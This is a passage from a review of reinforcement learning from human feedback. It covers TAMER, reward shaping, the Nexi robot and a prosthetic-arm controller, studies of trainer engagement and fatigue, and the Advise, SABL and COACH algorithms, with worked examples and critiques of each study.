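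To see why, suppose Sarsa estimates that reversing will take 30 more steps to reach the goal and going forward 28, so their values are −30 and −28. The trainer's model predicts 2 for reversing and −1 for going forward. With action biasing and a weight of 1, the scores become −28 and −29, so the car reverses. It still receives an environment reward of −1 for the step and learns from that alone, so the trainer has only affected what the car tries. If reversing turns out to be a mistake, its estimated value falls, and the trainer's influence also fades.

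If the program adds the prediction to the reward instead, the same step earns −1 + 2 = 1. Any loop with an average prediction above 1 now has a positive total reward, which creates a positive circuit in a task that had none. Even without a loop, the program learns values that mix the trainer's approval with the number of steps to the goal, and it has to unlearn them as the added reward fades. The added reward also affects behaviour less directly, because it has to change the action values before it can change the agent's choices.

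The bonus for moving to better states avoids the loop problem because it depends on the difference between the predictions for the new state and the old one. Without discounting, the bonuses around a loop add up to zero. Knox and Stone cite a proof by Ng and colleagues that a fixed bonus of this kind leaves the best policies unchanged. The bonus's weak effect suggests that their trainers' feedback mostly compared actions within a state, with little information about which states were better.

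Bahrpeyma's survey of August 2026 separates additive shaping, which adds to the task's reward, from reward replacement and "reward-adjacent guidance". By these definitions, the bonus and the added predictions are additive shaping, VI-TAMER replaces the reward, and action biasing fits best under guidance because it does not change the reward. Bahrpeyma also stresses that the classical guarantee for such bonuses assumes the function behind them stays fixed. Knox and Stone's 2010 models met this condition because training had already finished, but a model that keeps learning from a trainer would not.

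### Training while Sarsa learns

In Knox and Stone's 2012 paper, the trainer could also give feedback while Sarsa was learning from environment reward. The program could no longer simply reduce the trainer's influence after each attempt, because new feedback might arrive at any time. It also had to avoid applying feedback about one situation too strongly in others.

Their solution adapts the eligibility trace to record where training has recently taken place. The program describes each situation by a list of features f, scaled from 0 to 1, and keeps a trace e for each feature. A trace rises towards 1 when its feature is active during training and decays when training is off. The weight on the trainer's model is

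β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …),

where c is the maximum weight. Suppose two features are active, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 and traces of 1 and 0.5. The weight is then 90% of the maximum. In a part of the task the trainer has not recently dealt with, it is close to zero and Sarsa chooses almost alone.

One of the researchers trained the agents, starting either at the first attempt or after Sarsa had practised alone for 20 attempts in Mountain Car or 25 in the pole task. Agents with a trainer did better than Sarsa alone in every condition. They earned almost twice as much reward even in the least clear case, which was in the pole task. But each condition had only three runs, too few for a statistical test, and the researcher, as an expert, may have been unusually good at training with this method.

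Training from the first attempt gave the highest average reward over the whole run, as the researchers expected, because the agent benefited from the trainer for longer. To test whether Sarsa's earlier practice helped, they compared the two groups over the same number of attempts after training began. Agents that had practised did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the other, so a trainer who arrives late doesn't need to restart the agent.

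### Five behaviours for a robot

The MIT robot Nexi had no environment reward and used the myopic version of TAMER. Knox and colleagues wanted to show that a trainer could teach it different behaviours without changing the program. Nexi's only inputs were the distance and direction of an object that the trainer could move, and its actions were turning left, turning right, going forward and staying still. The trainer approved or disapproved with two buttons on a presentation remote.

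To predict live reward, the program averaged the feedback from the most similar situations in which Nexi had taken the same action. If it had 100 examples of an action, it used the ten closest. It also moved predictions towards zero when those examples were far from the current situation, so that a little early negative feedback would not make Nexi avoid an action everywhere.

The first author taught all five behaviours:

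| Behaviour | What Nexi learned to do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Go to | Approach the object and stop close to it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Turn from side to side unless the object is close in front | 4.7 | 6.9 |
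| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind it were pushing it away | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Nexi's slow changes of movement and lost tracking caused nearly all the failed sessions. With the tracking alarm in place, the trainer successfully taught the last four behaviours in consecutive sessions. They took much less time than the first, partly because of the alarm and partly because the trainer had gained half a day's experience and switched to a better strategy.

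The experiment shows that the same program can learn quite different behaviours on a physical robot. It reveals little about how easily other people could train the robot, since the only trainer was an author of the method, and the researchers did not score how well Nexi performed afterwards.

### A controller for a prosthetic arm

An artificial arm that responds to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles often needs repeated adjustment by a specialist. *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) explored whether wearers could adjust the arm themselves by approving or disapproving of its movements. The study used a simulated arm and muscle signals recorded from one person without an amputation, who repeatedly reached out, relaxed and pulled back their arm.

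The program had to turn these signals into speeds for the elbow and wrist. It used an actor-critic method, which has two parts. The critic estimates the value V of each state and, after every action, computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward and s′ the new state. A positive δ means that things went better than expected. The actor picks each joint's speed at random from a bell curve. When δ is positive, it moves the centre of the curve towards the speed it has just tried, and when δ is negative, it moves the centre away.

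The trainer saw the simulated arm with the desired position drawn over it, and pressed keys to give rewards of 0.5 or −0.5. To make training easier, the researchers had the program learn each joint separately before combining them. After less than ten minutes of interaction, the arm followed the desired positions most of the time, including on muscle signals recorded on a different day. Another controller, rewarded automatically for being close to the desired position, also succeeded, but it trained for two and a half times as many steps.

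The program discounted future reward steeply, despite a discount factor of 0.99. It acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its full value. The arm also had to keep following a moving target, so there was no final goal for it to avoid.

With such short steps, each key press was very brief compared with a person's reaction time, and the researchers found that learning went badly unless the reward lasted longer. They therefore made the reward from each press fade over several steps. The published formula keeps only 1% of the reward from one step to the next, so the reward would almost disappear within 10 milliseconds. The printed number may be a mistake, since a factor of 0.99 would fit their stated purpose much better.

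The experiment did not test whether a wearer could control a real arm and judge it at the same time. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017) addresses that combination. Because prostheses have gained more movable joints than their users can control with clear muscle signals, the paper suggests handing part of the control to a learning program.

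## Who the trainers are, and how they tire and differ

Researchers often test training methods on themselves. The robot Nexi, the wheeled robot that learned with COACH, and the 2012 agents that learned from both a person and environment reward each had a single trainer, who was one of the researchers. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in the related field of learning from comparisons. The review found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone other than themselves. They may have tested some of the rest only with simulated trainers.

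A paper's author can train much better agents than the public can. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) applied TAMER to Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros in which finishing a level earns 100 points. The first author's agents scored 120 points after 12 attempts, a score that a Sarsa agent took about 500 attempts to reach. In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), museum visitors trained the same program, and their agents' average scores stayed below 60. The comparison is rough, because the visitors had at most 15 minutes and their game included two harder levels.

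Ordinary people might not choose to teach by reward. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which people could teach a make-believe agent by demonstration, example or feedback, and could test what it had learned. Nobody used feedback alone, and those who used it nearly always tried another kind of teaching first.

### Teachers, critics and a misbehaving agent

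Knox and colleagues ran two experiments in which undergraduates trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. In the first, 27 students knew that the agent was learning from them, while 30 thought they were critiquing a recording. The researchers mostly expected the students who knew they were teaching to ease off once the agent played reasonably well, and thought this might harm its learning. If so, deceiving trainers about what they were doing might help.

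The two groups gave feedback about equally often over 720 placements, and their agents played about equally well. Because a study with too few people can miss a real difference, the researchers also calculated how strongly the data supported no difference. The odds were 4.67 to 1 for the amount of feedback and 4.28 to 1 for the agents' final performance, which is moderate evidence that the deception affected neither.

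In the second experiment, with 79 students, some agents deliberately played worse when the trainer went quiet. The program measured recent feedback with two running totals. After each placement it computed

a ← 0.2a + 1 if the trainer gave feedback, or 0.2a if not
b ← 0.2b + 1

and took a/b as the frequency. For someone who has responded to every placement, the frequency is 1. One silent placement cuts it to 0.2 and a second to 0.04, so the agent reacted almost at once. It ranked the possible placements by predicted live reward and chose at random among the best, the second best, one a quarter of the way down, the middle one and the worst. The lower the frequency, the more likely it was to choose badly.

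A second group had agents that misbehaved according to a different trainer's record, so their mistakes were unrelated to their own trainer's silence. A third group had ordinary TAMER agents. When the researchers later tested what the agents had learned by having them all play as well as they could, the ordinary agents did significantly better than both kinds of misbehaving agent (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024). The amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups.

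Knox and colleagues nevertheless conclude that misbehaviour draws more feedback. Their evidence is that, among the 36 trainers whose agents had learned to clear more than ten lines a game, those with reactive agents gave slightly more feedback than those with ordinary ones (p < 0.1). This is weak support, because misbehaviour made agents worse overall, and the trainers who succeeded despite it may have been unusually diligent to begin with.

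### A graph above the game

A gentler way to keep trainers involved is to show them how the agent is doing. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people trained Tetris agents online, as often as they liked for seven days. The researchers recruited 70 people aged 19 to 63 and analysed data from the 51 who completed the training properly. Some participants saw only the game, while others also saw a bar graph above it showing either the number of lines the agent had cleared in each game or the agent's uncertainty about each placement.

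| Graph | Trainers | Extra time spent | Extra placements | Extra key presses | Final lines per game |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 16 | – | – | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | 16 | 220% | 565% | 165% | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 128% | 274% | 390% | 645.1 |

Trainers who saw a performance graph or an uncertainty graph gave significantly more feedback than those who saw no graph. The performance group spread its feedback over many more placements, giving less than half as much per placement as the group without a graph, yet its agents had the highest average score. The uncertainty group pressed the feedback keys most and had the worst agents. Neither difference in the agents' performance was statistically significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24), so the experiment does not establish that the graphs affected what the agents learned.

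The uncertainty graph may have encouraged pointless feedback because of how the program calculated it. The program compared the current board with the three most similar boards on which the trainer had given feedback. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to those boards, nearest first, the uncertainty was

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.15d₃.

Suppose the distances are 10, 20 and 40. The uncertainty is then 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. If the trainer presses either key, the current board joins the list at a distance of zero, so the three distances become 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty falls to 6. Approval and disapproval lower the uncertainty bar equally, whether or not the trainer has judged the placement correctly.

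In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) tested this explanation by simulation. They took the feedback from the group without a graph and added random approval or disapproval to some of the placements that had received none. With random feedback on a quarter of those placements, the agents' final scores and average uncertainty came close to those of the real uncertainty group. After the first 400 placements, a rate of one half fitted the uncertainty better, so people may have become more distracted over time. The simulation shows that random presses could account for the poor agents, but it does not show that the trainers actually pressed at random.

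The agents made nearly all their gains in the first few hundred placements, whichever graph the trainer saw. Most of the extra feedback therefore came when the agent had little left to learn from it, which would help explain why much more feedback did not produce reliably better agents.

### Competing with friends and family

The next experiments added competition. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014), 85 people trained Tetris agents through Facebook. One group had the plain game, and another had the performance graph. A third also had a leaderboard comparing each person's agent with their friends' agents and everyone else's, and a fourth had all of this plus Facebook notifications about their ranking.

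People with a leaderboard trained for longer, gave feedback on more placements and produced better agents. Notifications raised the average training time further but lowered the median, which suggests they motivated a few enthusiasts but not the typical trainer. People who looked at the leaderboard more often also trained for longer and had better agents, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.89. Much of this correlation could arise because people who train for longer have more occasions to check the score, and those who are doing well have more reason to.

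The 2014 paper reports that notifications did not improve the agents, despite the additional training, but *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017) reports that they did. Both describe 85 participants and the same design, so the difference probably comes from the analysis. The 2017 article also considers how the agents perform under a scoring system closer to what the trainers may have been aiming for, which could change which group comes out ahead.

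The museum study was much larger. It involved 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, of whom 352 were children. Up to four relatives or friends trained Mario agents in the same room for 15 minutes, each at a separate table. Everyone saw a graph of their own agent's scores, and about half also saw how the others in their group were doing. The researchers told some people in each half that their facial expressions would also help train the agent, although the program used only the key presses.

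Competition had a small effect on feedback. Among people who had heard nothing about facial expressions, those with a leaderboard gave feedback on more of the agent's actions (p = 0.05), with an effect size of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1. Among those told to use their faces, the effect was 0.06 and not significant. Agents in the competitive groups scored higher, but the effects (0.04 and 0.05) could easily be due to chance. With hundreds of participants, a large benefit would have shown up. Competition had made people train for longer on Facebook, but it had little chance to do so at the museum, where sessions lasted 15 minutes at most.

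### Why trainers go quiet

Li and colleagues note that in several TAMER studies people gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. In the 2013 experiment, everyone without a graph had stopped by the 2,800th placement. Charts of total feedback can exaggerate how quickly individuals reduce their feedback, because the total also falls when trainers leave. The decline isn't universal, since the people who trained Sophie gave feedback more often for most of the session.

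The decline has four likely causes. Trainers may be tired, which is Li and colleagues' explanation. They may be bored, as Isbell and colleagues thought some of Cobot's users were. They may be satisfied with the agent and see nothing left to teach. Or they may have raised their standards, so an action that once earned praise now seems ordinary. Bahrpeyma describes this last cause as a tendency to reward improvement relative to the agent's current competence. An early study cited by Knox and colleagues also found that people changed how they spoke to a robot according to its past performance.

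The reason for a trainer's silence matters to any program that learns from it. A satisfied trainer's silence means that the last action was good, but a tired or bored trainer may stay silent regardless of what the agent did.

The comparison of teachers with critics is evidence against satisfaction as the reason trainers gave less feedback, at least during the first 720 placements. A teacher can stop when the pupil has learned enough, but someone critiquing a recording has no such reason to stop, and yet the two groups' feedback did not change differently over time. The results with misbehaving agents are also evidence against satisfaction. If trainers had given less feedback because the agent was playing well, bad moves should have prompted more, but across the whole sample they had no significant effect on the amount of feedback. However, many of those agents never learned to play well,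 so their trainers may not have noticed the difference.

Boredom fits the Tetris results better than tiredness alone, since a graph or a leaderboard gives people something to follow. Pressing a key is equally tiring with or without a graph, but people with a graph kept going for far longer. They also had a week in which to rest between sessions. Tiredness could matter much more in a single long session with no breaks.

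A direct test would change one thing at a time. Halfway through a session, the researchers could secretly replace the agent with an earlier, worse version. Satisfied trainers and those with raised standards should start to object, while tired trainers should stay quiet. A break, with the agent left unchanged, should make tired trainers respond more but have little effect on bored or satisfied ones. To detect raised standards, the researchers could insert the same mediocre action early and late in training. Tired trainers would respond to the later one less often, while trainers with higher standards would respond less favourably, perhaps disapproving of what they had once approved. MacGlashan and colleagues later tested part of this with a virtual dog, varying how it behaved before the action that people judged.

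### Measuring the effort

None of the engagement experiments reports measuring fatigue. Li and colleagues asked their Tetris trainers to rate the training on ten scales between opposite adjectives, but they analysed only the personality questions. More recent studies sometimes measure workload, usually with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 publications from 2020 to 2025 in which people trained robots with various kinds of feedback. A handful measured mental workload, but the review's list of psychological effects does not include fatigue.

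Coroiu and colleagues used the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire in a virtual-reality experiment with 44 people. Participants sorted crates beside a robot and gave a thumbs up or down on whether it kept enough distance from others. One group opened the rating panel whenever they wished, while the other had to answer after every third crate. The group that had to answer gave more ratings, 9.2 on average compared with 5.2, but did not report a clearly greater workload, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real difference. The ratings were also far sparser than in TAMER, where a trainer may respond to nearly every action, and the robot did not learn from them during the session. The experiment therefore suggests that a few extra ratings add little burden, but it is weak evidence about an hour of continuous training.

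It gives better evidence of whether the extra ratings are useful. In a questionnaire afterwards, people reported how safe they had felt overall, and their answers matched the ratings they had volunteered better than those they had given on demand. People approved 93% of the time when asked at fixed times, and 78% when they chose the moment. The prompt appeared just after the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. As with the uncertainty graph, prompting people increased the amount of feedback but didn't make it more informative.

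### How much trainers differ

Trainers differ most in the agents they produce. At the ninth test in the experiment with misbehaving agents, 23 of the 79 agents cleared no more than one line per game, 47 cleared over 100, and only two cleared between 5 and 20. Part of this gap must come from Tetris itself, because an agent that clears a few lines survives longer and can clear more, so a modest difference in teaching can become a huge difference in score. But after 720 placements and a practice period, nearly a third of the trainers had produced an agent that could hardly play.

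Trainers also differ greatly in how often they respond. Knox and colleagues excluded nine people from their second experiment because they had given hardly any feedback, and Coroiu and colleagues excluded four of their 48 participants because they had given none. Some of the differences in frequency may reflect how people understood the instructions. In their first experiment, Knox and colleagues told students to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. In the second, they told students to do so "if you feel it is necessary", and those training an ordinary agent gave less feedback than in the first.

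Trainers differ less in their balance of praise and punishment. Students in every condition of both Tetris experiments gave more positive than negative reward, as most of Knox and Stone's earlier trainers had. People can still change this balance in response to the agent's behavior, as most of those who trained far-sighted agents in Knox and Stone's maze did.

Consistency has received less attention, partly because researchers remove the least consistent people before they analyse the results. Li and colleagues excluded 63 of the 561 museum visitors. Ten lacked parental consent, never played the game, lost their connection or left early. The other 53, about one visitor in eleven, misunderstood the instructions, alternated rapidly between the two keys after getting stuck, or disturbed their relatives. A robot sold to families would also have to learn from people like these 53.

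Technical background seems to matter less than one might expect. The few people without computer science training did well in Knox and Stone's Mountain Car experiment, and at the museum even children could train Mario agents. Li and colleagues report that the effects of competition and facial expressions differed between adults and children and between men and women, but they give no figures. Personality has not reliably predicted training results either. Among the Tetris trainers who completed a questionnaire, competitiveness predicted neither the amount of feedback nor the agent's performance. Among those who saw the uncertainty graph, more empathetic people had worse agents (r = −0.73), perhaps because they tried harder to reduce the agent's apparent uncertainty. But this was one of 24 correlations in a small sample, so it needs replicating. A 2024 study of 50 trainers looked instead at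 cognitive skills such as reaction time.

None of these studies compared trainers who had practised with trainers who had not. Knox and colleagues gave all their students a short practice period, and the museum visitors had none because the researchers feared it would tire them. Practice did seem to help the researcher who trained Nexi, though the tracking alarm also played a part. To find out whether the gap between an author and a museum visitor comes from practice or from knowing how the algorithm works, researchers could teach one group how TAMER uses each key press and give another group equal time to practise.

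## Reading signals as evidence of the right action, 2013 to 2016

Trainers sometimes press the wrong key or misjudge an action, and they often give no signal. Between 2013 and 2016, two groups developed algorithms that allow for this by treating each signal as evidence of which action is right. The first, Advise, weighs signals from a trainer who is sometimes mistaken. The second, SABL, also learns from the trainer's silence.

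### Counting the labels

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), designed Advise for agents that also receive environment reward. The trainer labels actions "right" or "wrong", and the designer estimates C, the probability that a label is correct. For each action in each state, the program subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones and calls the difference D. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong to begin with, the probability that it is right is now

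C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D).

With C at 0.8 and D at 2, the result is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. A single "right" label would give 0.8. If C is 0.5, the result is 0.5 for any value of D, because the trainer's labels are no better than chance.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that counting labels amounts to turning them into values. Counting does produce a number, but the number measures the program's confidence that an action is right. Further approval raises this confidence without raising the action's value, so the agent has no reason to repeat a cycle of actions to collect approval.

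In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that each state has only one right action, so evidence for one action counts against the others. Each action's probability is then proportional to (C / (1 − C))^D. If C is 0.8, three actions with D values of 2, 0 and −1 get weights of 16, 1 and 0.25, or probabilities of about 93%, 6% and 1%.

The agent also learns from environment reward by Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action. The agent samples from these ranges many times and uses the fraction of samples in which an action has the highest value as the probability that it is the best one. It then multiplies each action's probability by the one from the trainer's labels and rescales the results to add up to 1.

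Suppose the agent's experience favours going forward over reversing by 70% to 30%, but the labels favour reversing by 94% to 6%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.042 for going forward and 0.282 for reversing, so the agent reverses 87% of the time. If experience later raises its confidence in going forward to 99%, it reverses only 14% of the time. The trainer's influence shrinks as the agent's evidence grows, so the designer doesn't have to choose how quickly it fades. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on this method.

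### Sparse and wrong labels in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a five-by-five grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a four-by-four grid without meeting a car or falling into water. A simulated trainer looked up the right action in a table that a person had filled in, and gave wrong labels at a chosen rate.

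The three competing methods, which Knox and Stone had already tested, were action biasing, control sharing and adding live reward to the environment reward. The table gives each method's gain over an agent without a trainer, first in Pac-Man and then in Frogger. Gains are measured over 300 games, where 0 means no gain and 1 is the largest gain possible.

| Simulated trainer | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Added reward |
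|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels every action, always correctly | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.11 |
| Labels 10% of actions, always correctly | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| Labels 50% of actions, 80% correctly | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.18 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Labels every action, 55% correctly | −0.01 / 0.02 | −0.33 / 0.05 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.47 / 0.00 |

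Advise did best in six of the eight comparisons. It also did almost no harm when the labels were nearly random, while the other three methods made the Pac-Man agent perform worse than it would have without them. In Frogger, adding more than 1 point of live reward per label could send the agent into endless loops, a familiar problem with live reward.

The comparison favours Advise, because it was given the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings that were tuned for a perfect trainer. Griffith and colleagues therefore tried other reward sizes for action biasing. In Pac-Man, a reward of 1,000 per label worked well when 80% of labels were correct, but when only 55% were, the agent did best by ignoring the trainer. A designer who uses action biasing therefore also has to know how reliable the trainer is, and has to express that reliability as a reward size, which is a less natural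 measure than C.

Advise tolerated some error in its estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the agent learn about as slowly as it would have without a trainer, while an estimate of 1.0 made it learn faster. The researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy when labels are scarce, because the agent may never get the labels that would correct a mistake.

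### Human teachers who know several ways to win

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with labels from 26 people. The participants watched five-minute videos of games in which Pac-Man paused after every move, so it was clear which move they were judging. The program used the first formula above, which allows a state to have several right actions, with C set to 0.7. An agent then played 1,000 games using each person's labels.

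| Source of labels | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The researchers had expected people to do worse than the simulated trainer. But the simulated trainer was based on a single winning strategy and marked moves from any other as wrong, whereas people could approve of several strategies. Part of the human advantage therefore comes from this limitation. The result also suggests that assuming a single right action can hurt learning in a game with several ways to win.

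People labelled only about 70% of the moves. Advise ignores unlabelled moves, as TAMER does. When Cederborg and colleagues counted silence as approval instead, the agents did better, even with labels from people who had been told that silence would count as criticism.

The videos showed fairly good play, so counting silence as approval may have helped simply because most of the moves were good, whether or not people meant it that way. Even without any human labels, an agent that treated every move in the videos as right did better than one that treated every move as wrong.

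### What silence means

Silence from a trainer who gives a treat for every correct action and ignores mistakes means disapproval, while silence from one who only scolds means approval. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, used this observation to develop an algorithm called strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL).

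SABL describes a trainer by three probabilities. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action they consider right with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one they consider wrong with probability μ₋. The probability of silence is therefore

(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ if the action is right, and
εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ if it is wrong.

Take a trainer who mostly punishes, with μ₊ at 0.9, μ₋ at 0.1 and ε at 0.05. This trainer is silent after 86% of right actions and 14% of wrong ones. Suppose a simulated dog can run in four directions, each equally likely to be right. It runs left and the trainer does nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that left is right becomes

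(0.25 × 0.86) / (0.25 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 0.14) = 0.67.

If the dog runs left again in the same situation and the trainer is silent again, the probability rises to 0.93. With a trainer who mostly rewards (μ₊ at 0.1 and μ₋ at 0.9), the first silence would have reduced it from 0.25 to 0.05. If the two silence probabilities are equal, silence changes nothing.

Each silence from the punishing trainer multiplies the odds that left is right by 0.86 / 0.14, or about 6. A press of the approval key would multiply them by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. One silence is therefore weaker evidence than one press, but two silences are stronger. The factor for a press is the same as in Advise with C at 0.95, so SABL's main addition is its use of silence.

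### Working out the trainer's strategy

SABL needs the probabilities of a trainer's silence in advance, and wrong values can seriously harm learning. If the values are set for a trainer who punishes mistakes, but the actual trainer instead rewards correct actions, the program treats the silence after each mistake as approval and repeats the mistake.

A second version, I-SABL, infers the strategy during training. It starts with a guess at the right action in every situation. Judging the trainer's record by that guess, it calculates how well each combination of μ₊ and μ₋ explains the signals and silences so far. It then gives each action the score

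α × (approvals − disapprovals) + β × silences,

where α is positive and β depends on the strategies that fit the record best. If the trainer has mostly been silent after actions that seem right, β is positive and silence counts in an action's favour. If the silences have mostly followed apparent mistakes, β is negative. The highest-scoring actions become the new guess, and the program repeats the calculation until the guess stops changing.

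If the program assigned probability 1 to having the punishing trainer described above, α would be 2.94 and β would be 1.82. An action with one disapproval and two silences would then score −2.94 + 3.64 = 0.70, so the program would treat the disapproval as a probable mistake.

### Dogs, rats and four ways of training

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms in a game where a virtual dog guards a field. Every two seconds, a rat approaches from one of twelve points around the screen, and the trainer teaches the dog to run towards the correct side. The volunteer trainers were computer science students and members of online dog-training groups. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) added studies with workers paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

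The researchers classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. The figures for paid workers combine the three studies that varied the agent's appearance.

| Strategy | Usually responds to | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Paid workers (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced | Right and wrong actions | 41% | 86% |
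| Reward-focused | Right actions only | 55% | 11% |
| Punishment-focused | Wrong actions only | 3% | 1% |
| Inactive | Neither | 1% | 2% |

The groups probably differed so much because of who took part. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to use mainly rewards. Whether the agent looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference. In both groups, very few people used mainly punishment, so silence rarely meant approval in this game, which is another reason to be cautious about the Pac-Man result.

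The first volunteer study compared SABL with two programs that averaged numerical rewards. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero, much as Cobot did. Of the 126 people who took part, 71 finished training at least one dog. The dog learned the right response to all twelve positions in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two programs.

However, this version of SABL assumed a balanced trainer, so it ignored silence too, and its advantage must have come from something else. It may have come from counting only the last key press after each action, which let trainers correct a mistake, while the other programs added up all the presses.

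The second volunteer study tests the value of silence better because it compared SABL with I-SABL. It had 43 participants, mostly people with dog-training experience, and 26 finished at least one session. I-SABL learned all twelve responses in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23% (p < 0.01), and I-SABL needed fewer steps when it succeeded. The two did about equally well until the dog knew three-quarters of the task, presumably because I-SABL first needed enough approvals and disapprovals to work out the trainer's strategy.

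Loftin and colleagues conclude that their algorithms need less feedback from real people, but for people they report numbers of steps and success rates. Their counts of feedback signals come from simulated trainers, which taught an agent to reach one of 48 possible goals on a larger grid, sometimes while avoiding obstacles.

| Simulated trainer | Signals, SABL assuming balance | Signals, I-SABL | Steps, SABL assuming balance | Steps, I-SABL |
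|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced | 40.5 | 39.1 | 46.7 | 44.4 |
| Reward-focused | 71.4 | 54.1 | 152.8 | 68.7 |
| Punishment-focused | 37.4 | 14.8 | 190.9 | 76.2 |

With the punishing trainer, I-SABL needed 60% fewer signals, because it learned from the trainer's silence and the trainer had less to punish as the agent improved. With the rewarding trainer, I-SABL needed 24% fewer signals, but the margins of error overlap. It also more than halved the number of steps. These trainers followed SABL's model exactly, so the reductions would probably be smaller with people.

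### Repeated mistakes, near misses and changing standards

Both algorithms assume that a trainer's mistakes are independent of one another, which is reasonable for accidental ones. Volunteers in the rat game gave the wrong signal about 8.5% of the time, and some said they had mixed up the keys or been too slow. But someone who wrongly believes that a move is bad will object to it every time. With C at 0.8, five such objections put the odds against a good move at 1,024 to 1. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Zhang and colleagues describe the use of C as a coarse way to allow for human error. In Advise, the environment reward may eventually correct the mistake, but SABL learns only from the trainer's signals.

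The assumption of one right action per state also fails when several actions are acceptable. Griffith and colleagues had to take 10 points off the alternatives in their games to make it hold. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) relaxed it by letting the probability of approval fall gradually with distance from the best action. If a dog has to choose a spot along the edge of the screen, for example, the trainer might approve of the best spot 90% of the time, a spot one place away 55% and a spot two places away 12%. This suits actions that lie along a scale, but some actions, such as turning left and picking up an egg, have no obvious distance between them.

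SABL also discards the strength of a signal. One trainer gave the dog up to five rewards for a correct response, and the program counted them as one. Loftin and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that extra presses might express frustration or a view of the agent's overall performance. They suggest that a later version could take a stronger signal to mean that the trainer is more certain.

Finally, the trainer's strategy may change. In the first volunteer study, 15% of sessions began with one strategy and ended with another, most often moving from mainly rewards to a balance of rewards and punishments. One person at first rewarded every correct response, then only some, and ignored mistakes throughout. Silence after a correct response became more common as the dog improved, but I-SABL fits a single pair of silence probabilities to the whole session. Neither algorithm accounts for trainers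 judging an action by how the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues later found that people do judge actions this way.

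## Feedback that depends on how the agent already behaves, 2017

TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume that the same action in the same situation should get the same feedback, however the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it was wrong, because people's feedback changed with how the agent had been behaving. They call such feedback policy-dependent, and they designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to learn from it.

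### The same step after good and bad behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog on a grid two squares high and five wide. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing two green squares directly in its way. The researchers told each person that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog went around them but first took an unnecessary step left, away from the goal, and a good dog took the shortest route around them.

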